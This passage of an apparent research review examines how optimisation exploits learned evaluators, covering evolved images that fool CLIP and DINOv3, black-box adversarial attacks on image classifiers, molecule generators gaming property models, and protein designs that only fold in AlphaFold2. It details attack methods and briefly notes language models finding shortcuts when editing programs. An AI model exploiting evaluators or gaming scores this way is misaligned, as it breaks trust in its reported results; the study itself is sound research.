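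A few hundred dots were enough to beat the average real photograph on OpenCLIP. With the same number of random dots, the target ranked first in 0.1% of cases, which is chance. The success rate also fell to chance when the search started from static. On the ImageNet captions, the search accepted only about 45 changes per image from static, compared with about 440 from a white canvas. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the smallest was the easiest to fool (96.5%) and the largest the hardest (72.5%).

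Images made for OpenCLIP and for DINOv3 look much alike to a person, as both are coloured dots on white. But when images made for OpenCLIP were shown to DINOv3, the target ranked first only 0.6% of the time. On another OpenCLIP model, which divides pictures into larger patches, it ranked first 1.1% of the time. The general look comes from the encoding and the blank start, while the exact positions and colours of the dots are fitted to one evaluator.

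The dots are also fragile. In a sample of 64 ImageNet captions, cropping the image to its central 90% cut the success rate from 93.8% to 4.7%, and a slight blur cut it to 18.8%. But the search scored only a single fixed view. If it had scored augmented views, it might have found larger blots or failed.

For other relatives of CLIP, the evidence comes from altered photographs rather than images made from scratch. Freiberger and colleagues repeated their gradient attack on photographs with three more models. The altered photographs clearly outscored ordinary photographs of the classes on SigLIP and BLIP, two newer image-text models, but only matched them on a version of CLIP with a convolutional image network.

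*FoCLIP* (2025) raised the CLIP scores of pictures by 27.3% on average while trying to keep them looking good. Turning the altered pictures grey cut their scores by 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for the originals. If these averages hold for a typical picture, the altered version scores about half as much as the original when both are grey, so turning it grey removes more than the alterations added. The alterations made the scores depend heavily on colour. A detector based on this drop was up to 91% accurate.

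The largest gap in the evidence is for multimodal language models and image reward models, which score pictures for quality or human preference. Neither *SPOOF* nor *SPOOK* tested its images on these models. In the closest studies, Nie and colleagues' altered photographs misled commercial image-text models, and Ran and colleagues' icons filled up with decorative lines when an aesthetic model supplied part of the reward. Neither study involved evolved stripes or static.

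Image classifiers and language models may well respond differently to these images. AlexNet had to divide its confidence among 1,000 object classes, but a language model that is free to answer in words can describe an image as coloured dots on white. It can't do that if it is asked "How well does this match a starfish, from 0 to 100?", and a reward model never can. A useful retest would therefore show a language model the same CPPN, static and dot images and ask for a description in one condition and a score in the other. It would also evolve new images against the score, since old exploits may fail only because they were fitted to another model.

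## Does a narrower or more biased encoding reduce exploitation?

A narrower encoding does not reliably reduce exploitation, and it can make exploits easier to find. Several attacks on image classifiers needed far fewer queries when they could add only smooth waves, squares or bands to a photograph than when they could change every pixel freely. An encoding helps more if it favours candidates that are good for reasons the evaluator has not learned. The clearest example comes from protein design, where freely mutated sequences failed in the laboratory but sequences that a second model generated for the same structures worked.

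### Exploitation as a gap

Let f(x) be the learned score of a candidate x, and q(x) the quality that the score was meant to measure, on the same scale. Exploitation is the difference between them:

gap(x) = f(x) − q(x).

For a picture of a starfish, q could be the share of people who call it a starfish without seeing a label. If a classifier labels the picture "starfish" with 99% confidence but only 5% of people recognise it, the gap is 94 percentage points.

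Comparing the gap between confidence and recognition after the same number of evaluations can be misleading. Suppose one encoding's images reach 99% confidence and 20% recognition, while another's reach 30% and 10%. The second encoding has the smaller gap, 20 points against 79, but only because its search has barely raised the score. Its images are also harder to recognise, and a longer search might raise their confidence without making them any clearer. A fairer test would compare how often people recognise images from each encoding at the same confidence, say 90%.

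A comparison at equal budget is still useful because it shows how far someone with a limited number of evaluations can get, but it doesn't show which encoding gives more meaningful pictures at a given score. For example, the much higher median confidence of CPPN images on AlexNet shows only that their search raised the score further than the pixel search did.

### Fewer candidates, faster search

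Suppose a narrow encoding can produce only the candidates in a set S, and a wide one can produce all of these and more, making up a set L. Then

max of f over S ≤ max of f over L.

With a perfect search and unlimited time, the narrow encoding can never reach a higher score. The largest possible gap can't grow either. But search maximises the score, not the gap, so its winner may have a larger gap under the narrow encoding. For example, Dawkins's biomorphs cannot have five-way symmetry, which rules out every proper starfish, so a classifier that gave one a high score as a starfish would be wrong.

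Real searches also stop early. Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 fools the evaluator under the wide encoding, and one in 1,000 under the narrow one. The chance of finding at least one in 5,000 random attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000 ≈ 4.9% for the wide encoding, and

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^5,000 ≈ 99.3% for the narrow one.

The narrow encoding may have far fewer exploits in total, but search finds one sooner because exploits make up a larger share of the candidates.

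The main argument for constraining the encoding is that learned evaluators make many of their mistakes on candidates unlike their training data. If an encoding cannot produce static, the search cannot exploit the evaluator's errors on static, and a search with fewer numbers to set has less freedom to fit one model's quirks. The main argument against constraint is that the evaluator also makes mistakes on the candidates that remain, and selection will find those instead. When CLIP scored only one fixed view, CLIPDraw's strokes scored highly but looked like nonsense, and language models still found shortcuts when they could edit only part of a program.

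Both arguments can be right about different encodings. What matters is how many of the high-scoring candidates that a search is likely to reach are exploits:

P(q is low, given that f ≥ t),

where t is the score chosen for the comparison. A constraint lowers this probability only if it removes a larger share of the exploits than of the good candidates.

### Attacks with smooth waves

Small changes to photographs are a convenient way to test encodings at equal budget. People still see the original object, so every wrong label from the classifier is an exploit, and the number of queries measures how hard the exploit was to find.

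In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) replaced the random noise that two attacks add to a picture with random mixtures of broad, smooth waves. The first, the boundary attack, starts from a picture that the network already mislabels, such as static, and moves it towards a photograph in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. On ResNet-50, smooth noise cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. The second is an evolution strategy that tries to make the network choose a particular wrong label. Smooth noise cut its median from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

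Part of the first saving comes from the modified boundary attack making one query per step, while the original makes two. Correcting for this leaves a saving of a factor of about 1.8, the same as for the evolution strategy.

Having fewer numbers to set does not explain the saving on its own. Suppose the picture has d numbers, the noise comes from a smaller space with m dimensions, and a share e of the gradient's squared length lies in that space. A random step in the smaller space typically changes the score

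√(e × d / m)

times as much as an equally long random step in the full space. For a randomly chosen space, e is about m/d, so the factor is 1 and the attacker gains nothing. If a space 1/64 the size holds a quarter of the gradient, the factor is 4. Smooth waves must therefore contain more than their share of the changes to which the network is sensitive. Consistent with this, random noise changed ResNet-50's labels most often when Guo and colleagues kept about 1/64 of the waves, and least often when they kept all of them.

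An attacker who has the exact gradient loses this advantage. Guo and colleagues ran a gradient attack in spaces of four sizes, looking for the smallest change that alters the label.

| Numbers the attack can set | Success rate | Mean squared change, relative to the full space |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (every colour value) | 100% | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 5.8 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 5.6 |

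When the search is efficient, the restriction only weakens the attack, as the inequality for S and L predicts. Sharma and colleagues also found that a gradient attack on NASNet, an ordinary network, was less effective when limited to low frequencies.

Guo and colleagues also tested the boundary attack on pictures that were compressed as JPEGs or reduced to fewer colour levels before being classified. The original attack made no progress, but the version using smooth noise still succeeded, because these defences mostly affect fine detail. Constraining an attacker can therefore move the exploits to where a defence is weakest.

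Two later attacks, *QEBA* (2020) and *GSBA^K* (2025), also draw their noise from low frequencies. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, *GSBA^K* sets 9,408 numbers instead of 150,528.

### Attacks with squares and bands

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) used an even simpler search. It first adds random vertical stripes to a photograph. At each step it recolours a randomly placed square, within a fixed limit on how far any colour value may change, and keeps the new version if the score improves. The squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink as the search goes on. Because they can overlap, the search can still build fairly fine patterns, so the squares act more as a bias than as a strict limit.

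The researchers compared changing a square of pixels with changing the same number of pixels scattered at random. All versions eventually fooled ResNet-50 on every photograph, so they can be compared fairly by their average number of queries. When the sign of each change was random, squares cut the average from 401 queries to 153. When all the changes in a colour channel had the same sign, squares cut it from 339 to 73.

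Squares probably work best because of how convolutional networks process images. A 3 × 3 filter responds most strongly if all nine pixels it covers can change together. A 10 × 10 square completely covers 64 positions of such a filter, a 20 × 5 rectangle with the same area covers 54, and a single row of 100 pixels covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square is the best shape in this respect, and rectangles came second in their tests, at 93 queries.

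The starting stripes can also be enough on their own. On another network, VGG-16, the median successful attack needed only one query, so at least half of the successful attacks worked with the first random set of stripes.

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, reduced the search much further, to four numbers. They used Perlin noise, a formula that film-makers use to draw textures such as clouds, and passed its output through a sine function to make wavy bands. The four numbers set the width and height of the pattern, its level of detail and the spacing of the bands. They limited the change in any colour value to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

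Even with random settings, the median Perlin pattern made Inception-v3 mislabel 57.7% of photographs, compared with 27.0% for random noise of the same strength and 22.3% for unaltered photographs. The wrong labels often included "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain", whose textures resemble the pattern's bands.

The table compares a search over the four settings with an earlier attack that estimates gradients across the whole image. The averages include only successful attacks.

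| Search | Query limit | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Perlin settings | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 |
| Four Perlin settings | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 |
| Whole picture | 100 | 36.7% | 29 |
| Whole picture | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 |
| Whole picture | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 |

Which encoding allows more exploitation depends on the query budget. At 100 queries the narrow encoding allows far more, but raising the budget to 1,000 adds little. Co and colleagues think this is because the encoding can produce only a limited range of patterns. The wide encoding overtakes it only with a much larger budget. A defender who worries about attackers with few queries should therefore test narrow encodings as well as wide ones.

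### A bias without a restriction

All these attacks favour changes to which the classifier is sensitive. A bias can also favour pictures that make sense to people, and it need not rule anything out. In Fort and Whitaker's layered pictures for CLIP, for example,

picture = ½ + ½ tanh(P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄),

where P₁ is a single block of colour, P₂ is a 2 × 2 grid, and so on up to full resolution, with every layer enlarged to the same size. The tanh function keeps the colours in the valid range. The last layer alone can produce almost any picture, so the encoding excludes practically nothing. If the program uses every size, the layers hold about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the pixels themselves. An encoding can thus have many more numbers to set and still give less noise-like results.

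The bias comes from how the gradient spreads over the layers. One number in the first layer affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient combines theirs. If most pixels need to become lighter, the contributions add up and this number changes a lot. If they need to change in random directions, the contributions mostly cancel, and only the finest layers respond. Broad areas of colour therefore develop faster than fine noise. The finished pictures had about the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs.

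Fort and Whitaker judged the benefit by eye and did not compare the versions at equal CLIP scores. They also report that the layers were not enough without random shifts and added noise. Quality still varied between runs and captions, and some CLIP models gave poor pictures for no obvious reason.

The layers also did not remove every exploit. CLIP still gave high scores to pictures with the caption written in them. Letters are large enough for the coarser layers to produce, so a bias against fine noise does not prevent them. To discourage written captions, the researchers used "Optical Character Recognition" as a negative prompt. They added "multiple exposure" to stop several images from appearing on top of one another.

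### Molecules and held-out models

Drug designers have a similar problem when they search for molecules that a trained model predicts will act on a particular protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, looked for a gap by using models that took no part in the search. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe and repeat the experiment:

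1. The researchers split a set of tested molecules into two halves.
2. They train two models on the first half, with different random seeds, and a third on the second half.
3. A search looks for molecules that the first model scores highly.
4. The other two models score the same molecules as the search goes on.

Three kinds of search were used, each with its own encoding. A genetic algorithm edited the molecule's atoms and bonds directly. A language model wrote molecules in a text notation called SMILES and learned from its best attempts. A swarm of search points moved through the input space of a trained molecule generator. The first evaluator's score rose well above the scores from the other two evaluators, which levelled off or even fell. This happened even when a trained network generated the molecules.

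However, Langevin and colleagues found that the models had disagreed before any search began. The data sets had only 667 or 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. Among ordinary molecules kept out of training, those with the highest scores from the first model differed from the third model's scores by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who simply picked the first model's favourites from a list would also have seen the other scores drop. A better measure subtracts this ordinary disagreement:

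excess gap at score t = gap for optimised molecules at t − gap for ordinary molecules at t.

When Langevin and colleagues made a correction of this kind, the scores from the other models were no lower than expected. They then set up two tasks on which the models agreed about ordinary molecules, and started the searches from molecules like those in the training data. None of the three methods produced a major gap in scores. This is good evidence that better evaluators and a suitable starting point can matter more than the encoding, although the researchers changed both at once.

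Even when the models agreed, the language model produced unrealistic molecules in both new tasks, with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains of sulphur bonds. All three models evidently made the same error, so their agreement does not measure q. *Generative and reinforcement learning approaches for the automated de novo design* explains that if a model gives higher scores to molecules with a certain chemical group, the generator may pack several copies of that group into one molecule. The same kind of repetition occurred when AlexNet gave higher scores to images with extra remote-control buttons.

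### Molecules that chemists can make

A molecule that nobody can make is useless as a drug, whatever its score. In *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, Gao and Coley (2020) checked whether proposed molecules could be made, using ASKCOS, a program that works backwards from a molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy.

Before optimisation, trained generators mostly reproduced the bias of their training data. The share of their molecules that ASKCOS could find a way to make was close to the share in the training set, which was 89.8% for MOSES and 68.3% for ChEMBL. After optimisation for the harder objectives, the share among the 100 best molecules was 32.7% for MOSES and 30.2% for ChEMBL. The two tests used partly different generators, but selection seems to have almost erased MOSES's advantage.

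On several objectives, few or none of the top 100 molecules could be made, especially with the two genetic algorithms. One edited graphs and the other edited text, so the choice between graph and text encodings was probably not the main problem. The language model's learned bias toward molecules like its training examples, which neither genetic algorithm had, may have given it some protection.

Changing the score worked better. When Gao and Coley multiplied the objective by a quick estimate of how easy a molecule is to make, the makeable share for ChEMBL, as measured by ASKCOS, rose from 30.2% to 80.2%. The best molecule's objective fell by more than 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale on some tasks, but in some cases the best makeable molecule had a higher objective than the best makeable one from the original search. ASKCOS is separate from the quick estimate, so the higher share is not merely the search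 raising its own score, though no chemist tried to make the molecules.

A stricter approach lets the generator build molecules only through known chemical reactions. This makes the molecules easier to synthesise but does not necessarily make them more like drugs. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) examined searches that optimised only a docking score, a computed estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein. The best molecules from RGFN, a generator restricted to known reactions, had a drug-likeness of about 0.23 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for a graph-editing genetic algorithm. Both values are low, which suggests that both searches exploited the docking score.

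Even a guarantee that a molecule can be made depends on the reaction rules behind it. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) points out that a molecule built from one program's reactions may fail another program's check because the two use different rules. The paper's own generator isn't restricted to one program's reactions and learns from a route-finding model's feedback instead. This is more flexible, but it adds another learned evaluator that a search might exploit.

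Some encodings seem to resist simple exploits. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) compared generators on a score that anyone can raise by making a very long carbon chain. Most generators repeated one pattern many times. JTVAE, which assembles molecules from a learned set of pieces, and the study's own models gave more reasonable results. But all the generators reached scores well above any in the training data, which the researchers considered a warning sign in itself.

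*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) lists molecules that cannot be made and scores that do not reflect the real aim among the persistent failures of molecule generators.

### Proteins that fold only in the model

Protein design allows a more direct test, because researchers can make the candidates and measure q in the laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a direct encoding has one gene for each position, with 20 possible values. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky and colleagues (2022) wanted new proteins whose copies join into symmetrical groups. They started from random sequences and kept changing them to raise the confidence of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts how a chain folds.

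Wicky and colleagues selected 150 designs with high AlphaFold2 confidence and tried to produce them in bacteria. Hardly any dissolved properly, and none of the few that partly dissolved had both the expected grouping and the expected structure. They suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, and compared these to the unrealistic images produced by maximising an image classifier's output.

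They then kept the predicted shapes but discarded the sequences. ProteinMPNN, a network from *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas et al., 2022), generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and AlphaFold2 predicted whether they would fold as intended. Many of these designs worked in the laboratory.

This is close to the equal-score comparison that the image studies lack. Both sets of sequences passed AlphaFold2's check and were designed for the same target shapes, but their quality was very different. ProteinMPNN learned from natural proteins which sequences suit a given shape, so its proposals reflect information that AlphaFold2's confidence evidently did not capture.

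The second search also applied less selection. As Wicky and colleagues note, it made only dozens of evaluations for each design, compared with hundreds in the first, which left less opportunity to fit AlphaFold2's errors. To separate the two effects, one could evolve ProteinMPNN's sequences for hundreds of further steps, allowing only changes to which ProteinMPNN assigns high probability. If the proteins still worked, the bias would explain most of the improvement, and if they began to fail, the lighter selection would explain most of it.

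New sequences can't help if the shape is impossible. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* (2025) used a genetic algorithm and AlphaFold2 to design solenoids, proteins in which a short unit repeats along a coil. Beta solenoids, which are built from flat structures called beta sheets, reached high confidence in as few as five generations, much faster than the other types, but failed in the laboratory. The researchers suspect that AlphaFold2's confidence is too high for beta solenoids with repetitive sequences. If so, this is a structured exploit, like the rows of buttons and stripes in images, and its regularity made it easier to find.

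Some designs would have failed without any exploitation. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (2026) collected 614 designs for single-chain proteins from 11 studies, and 269 passed every laboratory test. Most of the failures were proteins that clumped together or did not dissolve. Nearly all of Wicky and colleagues' first 150 designs failed, which is a much higher rate, although grouped proteins may be harder to make. The solenoid result is less clear, because many of the lowest success rates in the collection also came from proteins rich in beta sheets.
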